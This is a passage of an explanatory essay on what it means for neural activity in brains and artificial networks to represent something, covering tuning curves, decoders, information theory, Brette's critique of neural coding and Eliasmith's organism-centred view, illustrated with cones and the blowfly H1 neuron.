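# Representation in brains and artificial neural networks from the perspectives of the observer, the organism and the neuron

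## What it means to say that neural activity represents something

In neuroscience, psychology and machine learning, a representation is a state inside a brain or an artificial network that stands for something else, such as a place, a face or the tilt of a line. Much explanation in these fields relies on representations. Neuroscientists explain how a rat finds its way by citing cells that represent its location, and machine-learning researchers describe what a network has learned by describing its representations. Researchers agree far less about what makes it true that a cell or network represents something. Sprevak and Fallon, in *Intro to the Symposium*, attribute part of the difficulty to the word's everyday use. Familiar representations such as maps, diagrams and written words get their meaning by convention, and it is hard to tell how much of that applies to a cell or a network.

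Neuroscientists commonly say, for example, that a neuron in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes, represents the orientation of a bar. The claim goes back to the experiments of David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who from 1959 on described cells in the cat's cortex that responded selectively to a bar's orientation and size. The philosopher and neuroscientist Chris Eliasmith writes in *A new perspective on representational problems* (2005) that nearly all single-electrode work on the cortex has since followed their method of presenting known stimuli and recording how the cell responds.

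A scientist who repeats the claim today might mean only that the firing changes with the tilt of the bar. The claim can also mean that the cat relies on this firing to respond to the bar, for instance when choosing between two doors with different stripes, or that the firing works as a message to the cells it reaches. These claims need different evidence, because a cell's firing could follow the tilt closely without affecting anything the cat does.

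### Spikes, tuning curves and activation vectors

Neurons signal mostly by spikes, electrical pulses of about a millisecond that travel down a cell's output fibre to other cells. One spike from a cell looks much like the next, so scientists usually count them and report the firing rate, the number of spikes per second. To find out how the rate depends on a stimulus, they repeatedly show the animal a set of stimuli and plot the cell's average response against one property of the stimulus. This plot is called a tuning curve. A V1 cell whose tuning curve peaks at vertical might average 40 spikes per second for a vertical bar, 20 for a bar that leans 20 degrees to either side, and 3 for a horizontal one.

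A tuning curve describes how a neuron's response depends on the stimulus. A decoder does the reverse, estimating a property of the world from neural activity. In the example, a single cell firing at 20 spikes per second is ambiguous. The bar could lean left or right, or it could be vertical but faint, because the height of a V1 tuning curve changes with contrast (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2026, *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*). Combining the responses of many cells with different peaks removes most of this ambiguity, and experimenters have decoded orientation from V1 populations regardless of contrast.

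The simplest kind of decoder is linear. It multiplies each cell's rate by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

estimate = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ + b

Here r₁ to rₙ are the firing rates. The weights w and the constant b come from fitting the formula to recordings for which the experimenter already knows the stimulus. Pohl and colleagues distinguish two views of decoders. Some researchers only want to measure how strongly the activity depends on the stimulus, so they can use even a complicated decoder, such as a deep neural network, as long as they guard against fitting the noise in their data. Others treat the decoder as a model of how the brain reads the activity. They tend to use linear decoders because they assume that a single downstream neuron or layer could compute a weighted sum.

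Decoders of V1 activity have also predicted behaviour. Experimenters trained monkeys to report an orientation with an eye movement, and predicted the reports better than chance from single V1 neurons, even on trials when the stimulus contained no oriented signal. Pohl and colleagues take this as a sign that random variation in V1 caused what the monkeys saw. The result links the firing to the animal's choice, but prediction alone cannot rule out that something else caused both.

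Artificial networks have close counterparts to most of this. A unit, or artificial neuron, takes in numbers, multiplies each by a learned weight, adds the products and a constant, and applies a simple non-linear function to the total, such as one that replaces negative totals with zero. The result is the unit's activation, a single number roughly analogous to a firing rate. Units at the same stage of processing form a layer, and the list of their activations for one input is an activation vector. For a layer of 1,000 units, this vector is a point in a space of 1,000 dimensions. Researchers decode properties of the input from activation vectors much as they do from recordings of neurons, and they call such a decoder a probe.

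### Vehicle, content and system

Philosophers separate the vehicle of a representation from its content. The vehicle is the physical state that does the representing, such as a firing rate or a pattern of activations. The content is what the vehicle represents, for example that a bar is vertical. The vehicle of a printed word is ink, which does not resemble what the word means.

The vehicle can be hard to find. In a language model it could be a single neuron, a pattern of activation or a region of the activation space. Fintan Mallory, a contributor to the collection that Sprevak and Fallon introduce, argues against settling on any one of these.

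To represent something, a signal also needs a receiver, a part of the system that the signal affects and that acts on it. Philosophers also call this the "consumer" and neuroscientists the "reader". A V1 cell's receivers are the cells its output fibre connects to, and an artificial unit's receivers are the later units that take its activation as an input. Having a receiver may not be enough to make a signal a representation. In *When do neural representations give rise to mental representations?*, published in the online neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell gives the muscle stretch reflex as an example. The circuit responds when the muscle lengthens, with no need to make that information available to the rest of the nervous system. By contrast, a V1 cell that responds to a vertical line makes information about the line available to the next level of the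 visual system.

According to Eliasmith, a full claim about representation specifies a state, the content it represents, and the system with respect to which it represents that content. In his example, a cell in a monkey's visual cortex responds to faces, and its activity represents a face at a certain angle with respect to the monkey's brain. But the experimenter chose "a face" as the content, knowing what was on the screen, while the monkey's brain has only what comes in through the monkey's senses. The claim is about what the activity represents to the monkey's brain, but its content comes from the experimenter's knowledge. Eliasmith thinks it dangerous to let such outside knowledge decide what the cell represents.

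The three perspectives differ in that third place. From the observer's perspective, the person describing neural activity can see both the activity and its causes in the world. From the organism's perspective, which Eliasmith calls the animal's, the description is limited to what the whole animal or system can get through its own senses, actions and internal states. From the neuron's perspective, it is limited to the signals that reach one cell or unit and what that cell or unit does with them. A cell can have a perspective on Eliasmith's definition, which requires only a transmitter, a processor and some information that passes between them.

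### Smoke and fire alarms

Smoke carries information about fire, since anyone who sees smoke has more reason to expect a fire. This is statistical information. A state has it whenever the state depends on a cause closely enough that knowing the state reduces uncertainty about the cause. The usual measure is mutual information, from the communication theory of the engineer Claude Shannon:

I(s; r) = H(s) − H(s | r)

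H(s) is the uncertainty about the stimulus s before anyone looks at the response r, and H(s | r) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. If a bar is vertical on half the trials and horizontal on the other half, the uncertainty about its orientation is one bit. Suppose a cell fires fast on 90% of the vertical trials and 10% of the horizontal ones. Knowing whether it fired fast leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the response carries about 0.53 bits about the orientation. The measure is symmetric, so the orientation carries exactly as much information about the response, although nobody would say that the bar represents the cell. The calculation also doesn't classify any single response as true or false. When the cell fires fast for a horizontal bar, that only lowers the total information.

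If steam from a shower sets off a fire alarm, the alarm is false because it signals a fire when there is none. It can be false because people installed it to signal fires and leave the building when it rings. Smoke can't be false in this way. If smoke from a stage machine makes an audience think there is a fire, the error is in the audience's belief. Semantic content is content that, like the alarm's, can be true or false of a situation. Misrepresentation occurs when a state's content is false of the situation in which the state occurs.

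Vilarroya (2017), in *Neural Representation. A Survey-Based Analysis of the Notion*, gives the example of an animal that represents a fox as a rabbit. A scientist can call this an error only if they can establish independently that the thing is a fox. He also complains that neuroscientists use the two kinds of information interchangeably, often without specifying which they mean. We cannot tell from the 0.53 bits above whether the cell's stray response to a horizontal bar is more like smoke or the alarm. For it to be like the alarm, something in the brain would have to play the role that installers and residents play for the alarm, and many philosophers look for it in biological function.

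### What researchers mean by the word

The neuroscientist Konrad Kording, who has tried to sort out the uses of "representation", told Wojcik (*Defining Neural ‘Representation’*, 2022) that the word "might mean something very different from one professor to another." Two surveys give some evidence on whether it does.

In 2016 Vilarroya emailed 266 researchers who had recently published papers on either place cells, which are neurons of the hippocampus that fire when an animal is at a particular location, or statistical classifiers trained on patterns in human brain scans. He asked them for an intuitive definition of representation, whether it could be measured, and in what units, and 102 of them replied. All but one held that a representation involves something neural and something in the environment, but otherwise there were about as many definitions as replies. Some wrote that neural activity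 points to a feature of the world, others that it carries information about the feature, encodes it, or maps and mirrors it. Vilarroya warns against reading a separate theory into each verb. He thinks most respondents could accept the minimal definition that a representation is a pattern of neural activity that stands for some environmental feature in the brain's internal workings. At least one respondent pointed out that some "representations" only indicate something to the experimenter and have no direct bearing on how the brain operates.

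Favela and Machery (2023), in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, asked researchers to apply the word "represents" to invented experiments instead of defining it. Participants read about activity in the fusiform face area, a brain region known for its response to faces, or in a neuron there. They then rated on a seven-point scale how strongly they agreed or disagreed with six descriptions: that the activity represents the stimulus, is about it, identifies it, carries information about it, responds to it or processes it. After more than 14,000 recruitment emails, many of which university servers blocked, 736 people completed the survey. The analysis covers the neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers among them, after some exclusions.

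| What the experiment varied | Effect on willingness to say "represents" |
| --- | --- |
| A single neuron or a whole brain area | Little or none |
| Response to faces only, or to faces and houses | Psychologists agreed more when the response was to faces only; no clear effect for neuroscientists |
| A bare correlation with faces, or also a role in a wider network | None found |
| Nothing; a face area responds once to a house | Neuroscientists and psychologists tended to reject "misrepresents"; philosophers were less reluctant |

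An overwhelming majority in all three disciplines said that cognition involves representations. When asked about a particular case, however, neuroscientists and psychologists accepted that the neural activity responds to the stimulus or carries information about it, but on average neither agreed nor disagreed that it represents the stimulus. The answers clustered around that midpoint instead of splitting between strong agreement and strong disagreement. Differences between disciplines were also small, so researchers seem to share an uncertainty more than they disagree with each other.

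Favela and Machery predicted that scientists would be willing to speak of misrepresentation, but the prediction failed. They conclude that the concept of representation is imprecise, perhaps so imprecise that it doesn't distinguish representations from natural signs like smoke. In a discussion hosted by Middlebrooks (2025), *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term 'representation'?*, Machery explained that they now call the concept "unclear" because little follows for researchers from applying it, and "confused" because one word covers two different things.

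That reading may be too strong. A reader of Favela and Machery (2024), in *Precis of “Investigating the Concept of Representation”*, suggested that scientists might want to know more about a brain area before saying that it had made a mistake, and the reply conceded that the data cannot exclude this. Another reader noticed that the sample did not obviously include anyone from AI research, and a separate reply conceded that its narrowness was a limitation. Richmond (2023), in *Commentary: Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, accepts the finding but not the subsequent proposal to reform or drop the concept. A concept can be useful without settling which things fall under it. For example, engineers model traffic with fluid mechanics, but would give odd answers if asked whether traffic is a fluid.

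*What are we talking about?*, which introduces a series in the magazine The Transmitter, describes uses of "representation" that range from a simple correlation between a neural response and a stimulus to a model of the world that the brain can use offline, when the thing it models is absent. Its sixteen authors hold different and often opposing views, and they propose a catalogue of senses. According to them, cognitive scientists posit representations as the basis of thought, while neuroscientists use the word to indicate that they can detect behaviourally relevant information in neural activity. They raise the same doubt about artificial networks: when units in some layer respond like cells in a primate's cortex, it is not clear what the word adds beyond the fact that the network contains information relevant to its task. Pohl and colleagues also find the terminology disparate, but they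 are more optimistic about the practice behind it, which they think has followed one implicit framework all along.

Researchers also disagree about what to do with the word. In the 2025 discussion, Favela favoured getting rid of it, while Machery was more inclined to think that its looseness helps people in different fields talk to each other, as may have happened with "gene". Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa, in *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, likewise warn that an early definition can suggest precision where there is none. The neuroscientist John Krakauer, in *Where did real representations go*, calls such tolerance a sad fate for a deep and important concept. He told Middlebrooks that a week on a neurology ward, among patients who are losing the capacity for rich mental representation, would end anyone's doubts that it exists. He argued that what neuroscientists since Hubel and Wiesel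 have called representation is something else altogether. Rosa Cao, a philosopher who trained in neuroscience, was content to let them keep the word, but she objected to sliding from one sense to the other, so that a correlation in V1 is taken as an explanation of thought.

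## What an observer can read from neural activity

The observer's concept of representation is the easiest of the three to satisfy. A response r represents a stimulus property s if r depends statistically on s, as smoke does on fire. Let p(r | s) be the probability of the response r when the stimulus has the property s, and let p(r) be its probability across all the stimuli in the experiment. The response represents the property if p(r | s) differs from p(r) for at least one combination of r and s. If the two probabilities are always equal, r and s are independent, and knowing the response does not help the observer guess the property.

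The definition covers a little more than tuning. A cell could have a flat tuning curve, averaging 20 spikes per second for every sound position, while its firing rate varies more from trial to trial when the sound comes from the left. An unusually high or low spike count would then be evidence for a sound on the left, so the cell would represent position in the observer's sense.

### From recorded spikes to an estimate

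Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether a neuron in the auditory midbrain represents which side a sound comes from. The experimenter first chooses the stimuli, say a noise burst played 100 times from a loudspeaker on the left and 100 times from one on the right, in random order and always at the same loudness. The experimenter then chooses what to count as the response, such as the number of spikes in the 200 milliseconds after the sound starts, with ten or more counting as a strong response. If the neuron responds strongly on 70 of the left trials and 20 of the right trials, the estimated probability of a strong response given the stimulus, p(r | s), is 0.7 for a sound on the left and 0.2 for a sound on the right.

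So far the numbers run from the stimulus to the response. To go the other way, the experimenter inverts them with Bayes' theorem:

p(s | r) = p(r | s) p(s) / p(r)

Here p(s), the proportion of trials with each stimulus, is 0.5 for either side. A strong response has an overall probability of 0.45, the average of 0.7 and 0.2. After a strong response, the probability that the sound came from the left is therefore 0.7 × 0.5 / 0.45, or about 0.78. An observer who always guessed the more probable side would be right on 75% of trials.

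Mutual information sums up the whole table of probabilities in one number:

I(s; r) = Σ p(s) p(r | s) log₂ [ p(r | s) / p(r) ]

For each combination of stimulus and response, the formula divides the probability of the response given that stimulus by the response's overall probability. It then averages the logarithm of this ratio over all combinations, weighting each by its probability. This equals the reduction in uncertainty about the stimulus, H(s) − H(s | r). For this neuron, it is about 0.19 bits, out of the one bit needed to determine the side with certainty.

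That number depends on the experiment as well as on the neuron. If only 10% of the sounds had come from the left, the neuron could still have responded with the same probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2. But a sound that evoked a strong response would then have had only a 28% probability of coming from the left, and the information would have fallen to 0.07 bits.

### The cone and the "overwise neuron"

The experimenter also decides what to keep constant, which matters more. Cones are the light-sensitive cells in the retina that make colour vision possible. In a simplified cone, the response equals the intensity of the light multiplied by the cone's sensitivity to its wavelength. Suppose the sensitivity is 0.8 at wavelength A and 0.4 at wavelength B. If the experimenter fixes the intensity at 100, the cone's response is 80 to A and 40 to B, so anyone who sees the response can tell which light was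 on. By the observer's definition, the cone represents wavelength perfectly.

If the intensity varies, different wavelengths can produce the same response. Light A at an intensity of 100 gives 100 × 0.8 = 80, and light B at an intensity of 200 gives 200 × 0.4 = 80. An observer who sees a response of 80 can identify the wavelength only if they know the intensity, as they did in the first experiment because they had set it. If all four combinations of wavelength and intensity are equally common, half of all responses are 80, and the information about wavelength drops from one bit to half a bit. With n equally common intensities, each twice the one before, it drops to 1/n bits, so ten intensities leave 0.1 bits. Real cones are more complicated but have the same limitation, because a photon's wavelength doesn't affect the cone's response once the cone has absorbed it. Another experimenter could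 fix the wavelength, vary the intensity, and conclude that the same cone represents intensity.

In 1979, Francis Crick warned against "the fallacy of the overwise neuron". People commit it when they credit a single cell with a distinction that only many cells together, or an experimenter with a record of the experiment's settings, could make.

Real neurons depend on far more than two variables. Rahnev, in *The Bayesian brain*, writes the response to a tilted bar as p(r | s, Θ), where Θ stands for everything else that affects the firing, including the bar's size and colour, the background, the illumination, the contrast, and the animal's attention, arousal and metabolic state. To get from this to a p(r | s) that holds outside the laboratory, one has to average over all the values that Θ can take:

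p(r | s) = Σ p(r | s, Θ) p(Θ | s)

Ten such variables with ten values each already make ten billion combinations. Rahnev concludes that for many kinds of response a real brain could not carry out this calculation. The experimenter avoids it by holding Θ fixed. The experimenter also knows when the stimulus came on, and so which spikes to count as the response, whereas brain activity is an unbroken stream of spikes. Finally, the experimenter starts with the full list of possible stimuli, which a brain would have to learn. Rahnev raises these points against the claim that the brain literally applies Bayes' theorem to its own activity, and they don't apply to the experimenter's use of the theorem.

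### Sensitivity and encoding

Brette (2018), in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?*, bases a general objection to the coding metaphor on cases like the cone. He accepts that neurons are sensitive to stimulus properties but denies that they therefore encode them. A cone is sensitive to wavelength because its response changes when only the wavelength changes. For the response to encode wavelength as Morse code encodes letters, an observer would have to be able to recover the wavelength from it, as anyone with the Morse table can recover letters from dots and dashes. But even an observer who knows the cone's sensitivity curve also needs the light's intensity, which can't be determined from the response alone.

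Brette's main example is sound localisation, his own field. A sound from the left reaches the left ear a fraction of a millisecond before the right. Many neurons in the brainstem and midbrain fire at rates that depend on this interaural time difference. To measure this, experimenters play the same sound to both ears and vary only the delay. They often evaluate the results with an "ideal observer", a calculation of the best possible estimate of the delay from each response, given the exact p(r | s) for that experiment.

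Supporters of "slope coding" infer from the performance of ideal observers that the steep part of a cell's tuning curve, rather than its peak, encodes a sound's location. Suppose a cell fires at 20 spikes per second when the sound reaches both ears together, and its rate climbs by 2 spikes per second for every 10 microseconds of delay until it levels off near a peak of 60. A small change in the delay barely affects the rate around the peak but clearly affects it on the slope, so an ideal observer discriminates delays best there. Recordings from guinea pigs made the idea attractive because many cells had their peaks at delays longer than such a small head can produce, which left only the slopes within the natural range.

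The inference depends on the sound staying the same. In this example, a delay of 100 microseconds gives 40 spikes per second. If a louder sound raises the cell's rate by a quarter, the same delay gives 50 spikes per second, and an observer who still uses the old curve will read it as 150 microseconds. The observer cannot tell from the spike count that the loudness has changed. Brette concludes that such codes can represent much less than researchers generally imply, because they depend on experimental details that the spike count does not convey. Even an accurate reading of the delay would not always give the sound's location. In *Neural coding*, his response to the commentaries, Brette (2019) points out that the time difference from a fixed source varies substantially with the sound's spectrum, yet animals still turn to where the sound is.

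The relation between stimulus and response can also change while the stimulus stays the same. Many sensory neurons adapt, so their firing declines when a stimulus continues. A neuron might respond to a bright light with 80 spikes per second at first and 40 a few seconds later, the same rate as its initial response to a dim light. Some researchers explain adaptation as a way to increase the information a neuron transmits. Brette objects that the information increases only for someone who knows how the code has changed, as an external observer does. To claim the same gain for the organism, researchers would have to show that later stages of processing compensate precisely for the change.

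Tuning curves in V1 also shift with the task the animal is doing. The neuroscientists Charles Gilbert and Wu Li reviewed this evidence and suggested that higher areas instruct V1 neurons to perform a particular calculation and interpret the returning signal accordingly. Brette asks what would happen if a neuron received conflicting instructions from several such areas. The explanation leaves this question open, though Brette doesn't show that it can't be answered.

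Brette thinks that researchers overlook these problems because the word "code" combines the ideas of correspondence, representation and causation. In Morse code, patterns of dots and dashes correspond to letters. They also represent words to the person who receives them, and they have effects because that person acts on the message. A tuning curve demonstrates a correspondence under the conditions of one experiment, and "the neuron encodes orientation" can be a literal report of that correspondence. But when researchers add that the brain "decodes" or "reads" the neuron, they also assume representation and causation, which the experiment did not test. Brette also argues that a code is informative only to those who already know what it refers to.

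### What the measurements are good for

By Brette's own account, most of the commentators agreed that researchers often misuse the coding metaphor, but they disagreed about whether the misuse is inherent in the metaphor. The statistical concept of coding is quite useful for measurement.

For one thing, it sets limits. If a later stage of processing receives only r and turns it into some function f(r), then

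I(s; f(r)) ≤ I(s; r)

According to the data-processing inequality, processing a signal cannot add information about its source. If a neuron's spike count carries 0.19 bits about which side a sound comes from, a cell that receives only that count cannot extract more than 0.19 bits about the side under the same conditions. A researcher can therefore reject some theories of how the brain locates sounds without knowing what the later cells do. Researchers can also use bits to compare spike counts with spike times, or one brain area with another.

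Information theory also helps explain why some sensory cells respond as they do. A cell with n distinguishable levels of response can convey at most log₂ n bits, and without noise it reaches this limit only by using all the levels equally often. It should therefore devote most of its response range to the contrasts that are most common in its surroundings. In 1981 the biologist Simon Laughlin compared the responses of cells in the fly's visual system with the contrasts in natural scenes and found a close match. Brette concedes this use of the theory. He writes that turning light into a biological signal can reasonably count as a problem of communication, as can getting a picture through the bottleneck of the optic nerve, so it makes sense to ask about noise and redundancy in both cases. He is much more doubtful when the supposed message is a property such as being a tree, which may be an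 abstraction that the mind constructs and not something already in the world to be transmitted.

Populations of neurons offer a partial answer to the overwise neuron. Add a second type of cone to the example, with a sensitivity of 0.2 to wavelength A and 0.6 to wavelength B:

| Light | First cone | Second cone | First divided by second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, intensity 100 | 80 | 20 | 4 |
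| A, intensity 200 | 160 | 40 | 4 |
| B, intensity 100 | 40 | 60 | 0.67 |
| B, intensity 200 | 80 | 120 | 0.67 |

The two lights that gave the same response in the first cone give very different responses in the second. The ratio of the two cones' responses depends only on the wavelength, so an observer who has both responses can work out the wavelength without knowing the intensity. Decoders of V1 populations can recover a bar's orientation at different contrasts for a similar reason.

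But two cones remove only the ambiguity that comes from intensity. Suppose the first cone has a sensitivity of 0.6 to a third wavelength, C, and the second has a sensitivity of 0.4. At an intensity of 100, light C produces responses of 60 and 40. A mixture of A and B at an intensity of 50 each produces the same responses, 40 + 20 = 60 in the first cone and 10 + 30 = 40 in the second. Screens use this kind of match to make yellow from red and green light. Adding cells with different sensitivities removes more ambiguities, but an observer still has to find out which variables matter outside the experiment and whether the cells' combined responses distinguish them.

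Two commentators, Sidney Lehky and Anne Sereno, proposed also looking at the relations between population responses, such as how similar the responses to two objects are. They called this "intrinsic coding" because it doesn't define each response by something outside the brain. Brette replied that it is the observer who notices the similarities. Two responses can be similar without anything in the brain representing their similarity. He also sees no difference in kind between the response of one neuron and the responses of many. The cone example suggests that he is right about this and that it matters little for measurement. The second cone adds information about wavelength, but the two responses together still only correspond to wavelength and aren't a message about it.

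### The replies and Brette's rejoinder

The psychologist Charles Gallistel defends the coding framework in *Our understanding of neural codes rests on Shannon's foundations* (2019), arguing that Shannon's theory is the basis for understanding how information flows from the world into the brain. The theory requires a set of possible messages, which Gallistel says the structure of the brain determines. Many of them convey quantities such as distances, directions and durations. One of his examples is an animal that navigates by the sun. If its destination lies due east, at 90 degrees, and the sun is at 150 degrees, the destination is 60 degrees to the left of the sun. Gallistel argues that the animal's brain must perform this subtraction to find the angle at which to hold the sun's image, and so must encode the angles.

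Brette answers that the evidence for the subtraction comes entirely from behaviour. It shows that the animal acts as if it subtracted one angle from another, but many mechanisms could produce that behaviour, so it implies nothing specific about the animal's neurons. Rahnev makes the same distinction for the Bayesian brain, between behaving as if one applied Bayes' theorem and having neurons that represent its terms. Gallistel does address a real weakness of the observer's concept, since in his version the experimenter no longer decides what the possible messages are. But that also makes his claim harder to establish, because one would have to show which messages the brain itself distinguishes, as well as a dependence between spikes and the experimenter's stimuli.

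Schultz and Gava (2019) defend a more modest position in *Neural codes*. They regard brains as information-processing systems that nobody can understand without information theory. In their view, researchers must find out how the brain represents external signals before applying other engineering tools, such as control theory, to what brain circuits do during behaviour. They define neural codes as the rules by which events in the world map onto neural activity, and Brette seems to have little reason to object to that definition.

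Brette gives the heart as an example. It contains cells that spike faster when a person runs faster, so by the statistical definition they encode running speed. Schultz and Gava reject the example because no reasonable coding analysis would pick those variables. Brette replies that what counts as reasonable is what needs defining, and that a rule mapping events in the world to spikes doesn't exclude the heart. His argument is stronger. One could exclude the heart by requiring that some other part of the body use its spikes as a sign of speed, but p(r | s) includes no condition about use. One could also accept that heart cells represent running speed in the observer's sense, and say that this sense is very weak.

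The philosopher Justin Garson defended the coding metaphor on historical grounds. In the early twentieth century, the physiologist Edgar Adrian showed that firing rates rise with the intensity of a stimulus, and Garson found it hard to see how Adrian could have asked how the two were related without thinking of a code. But Brette pointed out that meteorologists study how rain depends on air pressure without supposing that one encodes the other. If he is right, neuroscientists could keep all their measurements without talking about codes.

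Lee de-Wit and colleagues took a position between the two sides. They agreed with Brette that researchers concentrate too much on what an experimenter can decode, and proposed asking what the brain might be able to decode from the same activity. Brette thinks this question still takes the observer's perspective. A decoder turns a signal back into the terms of the original message, as a telegraph clerk turns clicks into letters, but the brain only turns its spikes into more neural activity, not back into angles or wavelengths. This is a good objection to the word "decode", but a weaker one to the research that de-Wit and colleagues had in mind. An experimenter can use a linear decoder to find out how much information a downstream cell could access, and then test separately whether any cell uses it.

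Brette's rejoinder also describes a case in which he believes talk of codes did damage. Mammals locate high-pitched sounds mostly by the difference in intensity between the two ears. Models of this ability included a stage that subtracts one intensity from the other, so researchers looked for neurons whose firing followed the difference and found them in the lateral superior olive, a part of the brainstem. For decades the standard account held that these neurons encode the difference by subtraction. In 2018 Tom Franken, Philip Joris and Philip Smith reported that earlier experimenters had recorded from the wrong cells. The neurons that fitted the model were local interneurons. Experimenters had missed the principal cells, which send signals on to other areas and respond only briefly to sounds from the side. Brette calls the standard model a fiction that the coding narrative had sustained.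 But the correlation was real, and the interneurons still represent the intensity difference in the observer's sense. Researchers went wrong in assuming that a cell with the expected correlation must be the one that passes the information on.

### Many correlates and no errors

Even with perfect measurements, the observer's concept gives no way to choose among the things a response correlates with. Strong firing in the midbrain neuron correlates with the side the sound comes from, but also with the time difference at the ears, the movement of the eardrums, the spikes in the auditory nerve, and the loudspeaker that the experimenter's computer switched on. By the definition, the neuron represents all of them. Further experiments can shorten the list. If the experimenter swaps the loudspeakers and the neuron still responds to the same side, that rules out the particular loudspeaker. But no such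 test rules out the nerve spikes, because the sound affects the neuron through them.

An observer who picks the correlate about which a neuron's response carries the most information will tend to pick an event inside the animal's head rather than one in the outside world. By the data-processing inequality, if a sound's position affects the neuron only through the auditory nerve, the neuron's response carries at least as much information about the nerve's spikes as about the position. Comparing cells by the same measure gives an equally odd result. The cells of the retina together carry at least as much information about which face is on a screen as any later area that gets its information about the face from them, so by this measure the retina represents faces at least as well as the face cells do.

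A response that has no single content also cannot be wrong. When the midbrain neuron responds weakly to a sound from the left, the observer's best guess is that the sound came from the right. The observer can discover this mistake by checking which loudspeaker was on, but nothing inside the animal can make that check. Brette notes on his blog, in *What is computational neuroscience?*, that the organism could never tell from the activity alone whether something other than its usual cause had produced it.

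Whether the observer's guess counts as an error depends on which property the observer has chosen to decode. If an experimenter fits a decoder to the single cone at an intensity of 100 and then shows the cone light B at an intensity of 200, the cone's response is 80 and the decoder outputs "A", which is wrong as an estimate of the wavelength. But 80 is exactly right as a measure of intensity times sensitivity, and nothing in the statistics favours judging the cone by wavelength.

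## What neural activity can tell the organism itself

Unlike the experimenter, an animal has no record of which loudspeaker was on. Two concepts of representation start from the organism's perspective, which excludes such outside knowledge. Eliasmith keeps the statistics of the observer's concept but reverses their direction, going from the response to the stimulus. Brette and the philosopher and psychologist Mark Bickhard go further and ask what the organism itself could find out about the things its neural activity corresponds to, and whether it could ever discover a mistake.

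### From the response back to the stimulus

The usual single-cell experiment produces p(r | s), the probability of a response given a known stimulus. Eliasmith objects that this function describes how to cause certain states in an animal, which isn't the problem the animal has to solve. A frog's brain has to use neural activity to react to bugs, so it needs p(s | r), the probability of a stimulus given the response. Eliasmith finds an early example of this approach in FitzHugh's 1958 work. FitzHugh tried to infer the stimulus from a nerve fibre's response and used his own knowledge of the stimulus only afterwards, to check his answers.

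Both functions come from the joint probability p(s, r), which gives the probability that a stimulus and a response occur together:

p(s, r) = p(r | s) p(s) = p(s | r) p(r)

Dividing by p(r) gives Bayes' theorem. The two approaches therefore need the same data, but Eliasmith thinks experimenters often neglect p(s), which ought to match the animal's natural surroundings.

Suppose a cell fires with a probability of 0.9 when a target, such as an edible insect, is in view, and with a probability of 0.05 otherwise. If half of all trials in the laboratory contain a target, the probability that there is a target when the cell fires is

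0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5) ≈ 0.95

Now suppose that only 1% of natural events are targets:

0.9 × 0.01 / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.15

Out of 10,000 natural events, the cell fires for 90 of the 100 targets and for 495 of the 9,900 other events. The cell is the same, but the best guess after a spike is "target" in the laboratory and "no target" in nature. If an experimenter concludes from the laboratory trials that a spike means "target", that conclusion depends partly on how often targets were presented. If the experimenter presents only targets, p(s) equals one, and the best guess is "target" even when the cell does not fire.

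The choice of the other stimuli matters too. If the experimenter alternates insects with blank screens, the 0.05 figure applies only to blank screens. Outside the laboratory, the cell might also fire for half of all drifting leaves. If leaves are ten times as common as insects, it will fire for more than five leaves for every insect it fires for.

Acting on a 15% chance of food may still be sensible for the animal, because the spike has raised that chance from 1% and snapping at a leaf does little harm. So the most probable cause of a response need not be the one that matters most to the animal. Theories of function build on this point. A natural p(s) is also hard to specify, because an animal's own movements change what it senses next. AI researchers who commented on Brette's article made a similar point about artificial agents, saying they saw no predetermined set of stimuli for such agents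 to encode.

Eliasmith's approach changes both how a response is measured and what content is assigned to it. If an experimenter shows a monkey a face at 45 degrees and a face cell fires, the standard method gives "45 degrees" as the content. But given the lighting and whatever hides part of the face, the same firing might more often indicate 50 degrees. From the animal's perspective, the content is then the hypothesis that there is a face at 50 degrees, which is false in this case.

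The philosopher Fred Dretske had also defined information by the probability of the stimulus given the response, but he required that probability to be one. By his standard, the spike doesn't carry the information that a target is present in either setting, because 0.95 isn't enough. Eliasmith replies that no measured response would meet this standard, and that only an observer with complete knowledge of the conditions could verify that a response met it.

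### The blowfly's H1 neuron

Eliasmith's main evidence comes from H1, a neuron in the blowfly's visual system that is about four synapses away from the photoreceptors and responds to horizontal motion. In *Statistical Reliability of a Blowfly Movement-Sensitive Neuron*, de Ruyter van Steveninck and Bialek measured how well the response of this one cell distinguishes between similar brief stimuli. They also recorded from photoreceptors to measure the noise in the fly's visual input.

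In related work, the two researchers tethered a fly and recorded from H1 for long enough to estimate the joint probability of the velocity and the number of spikes in a short time window. Eliasmith compares two curves from these data. The average number of spikes at each velocity forms an S-shaped curve, like many curves from standard experiments. The average velocity for each number of spikes forms a nearly straight line.

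The same recordings can give such different curves because the first curve shows the average spike count at each velocity, while the second shows the average velocity at each spike count. Suppose a cell fires five spikes, its maximum, whether the scene moves at 40, 60 or 80 degrees per second. The first curve is flat from 40 to 80. The second has a single point for five spikes, at the average of the velocities that produce them. That average is 60 degrees per second if the three velocities are equally common, but 46 if 40 is eight times as common as each of the others.

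Eliasmith considers the straight line encouraging because linear relations are much easier to analyse and the relation between a cell and what it represents may be simpler than it looks from outside. A receiver could also use a linear relation with little more than a weighted sum. But the example shows that the shape of the second curve depends on the mix of velocities, so the line found for a tethered fly may not be straight when the fly steers itself. The line also doesn't show whether anything in the fly reads H1 in this way.

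There is better evidence that the fly depends on cells like H1. According to *Features and dimensions*, estimates of motion from the spikes of the fly's motion-sensitive neurons can be nearly as precise as diffraction and the random arrival of photons at the eye allow. The paper concludes that these neurons represent most of what the fly knows about visual motion, but questions whether they respond simply to velocity. *Real time encoding of motion* lists other results, including that one or two spikes are enough to distinguish movements that differ by a tenth of the spacing between photoreceptors.

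That list also includes the total information that "we (or the fly)" can extract from the spikes. The same physical limits apply to the experimenters and the fly, but the phrase obscures the fact that only the experimenters had a record of the motion, which they compared with the spikes to learn how to interpret them.

### Third-person knowledge, filtered through the animal

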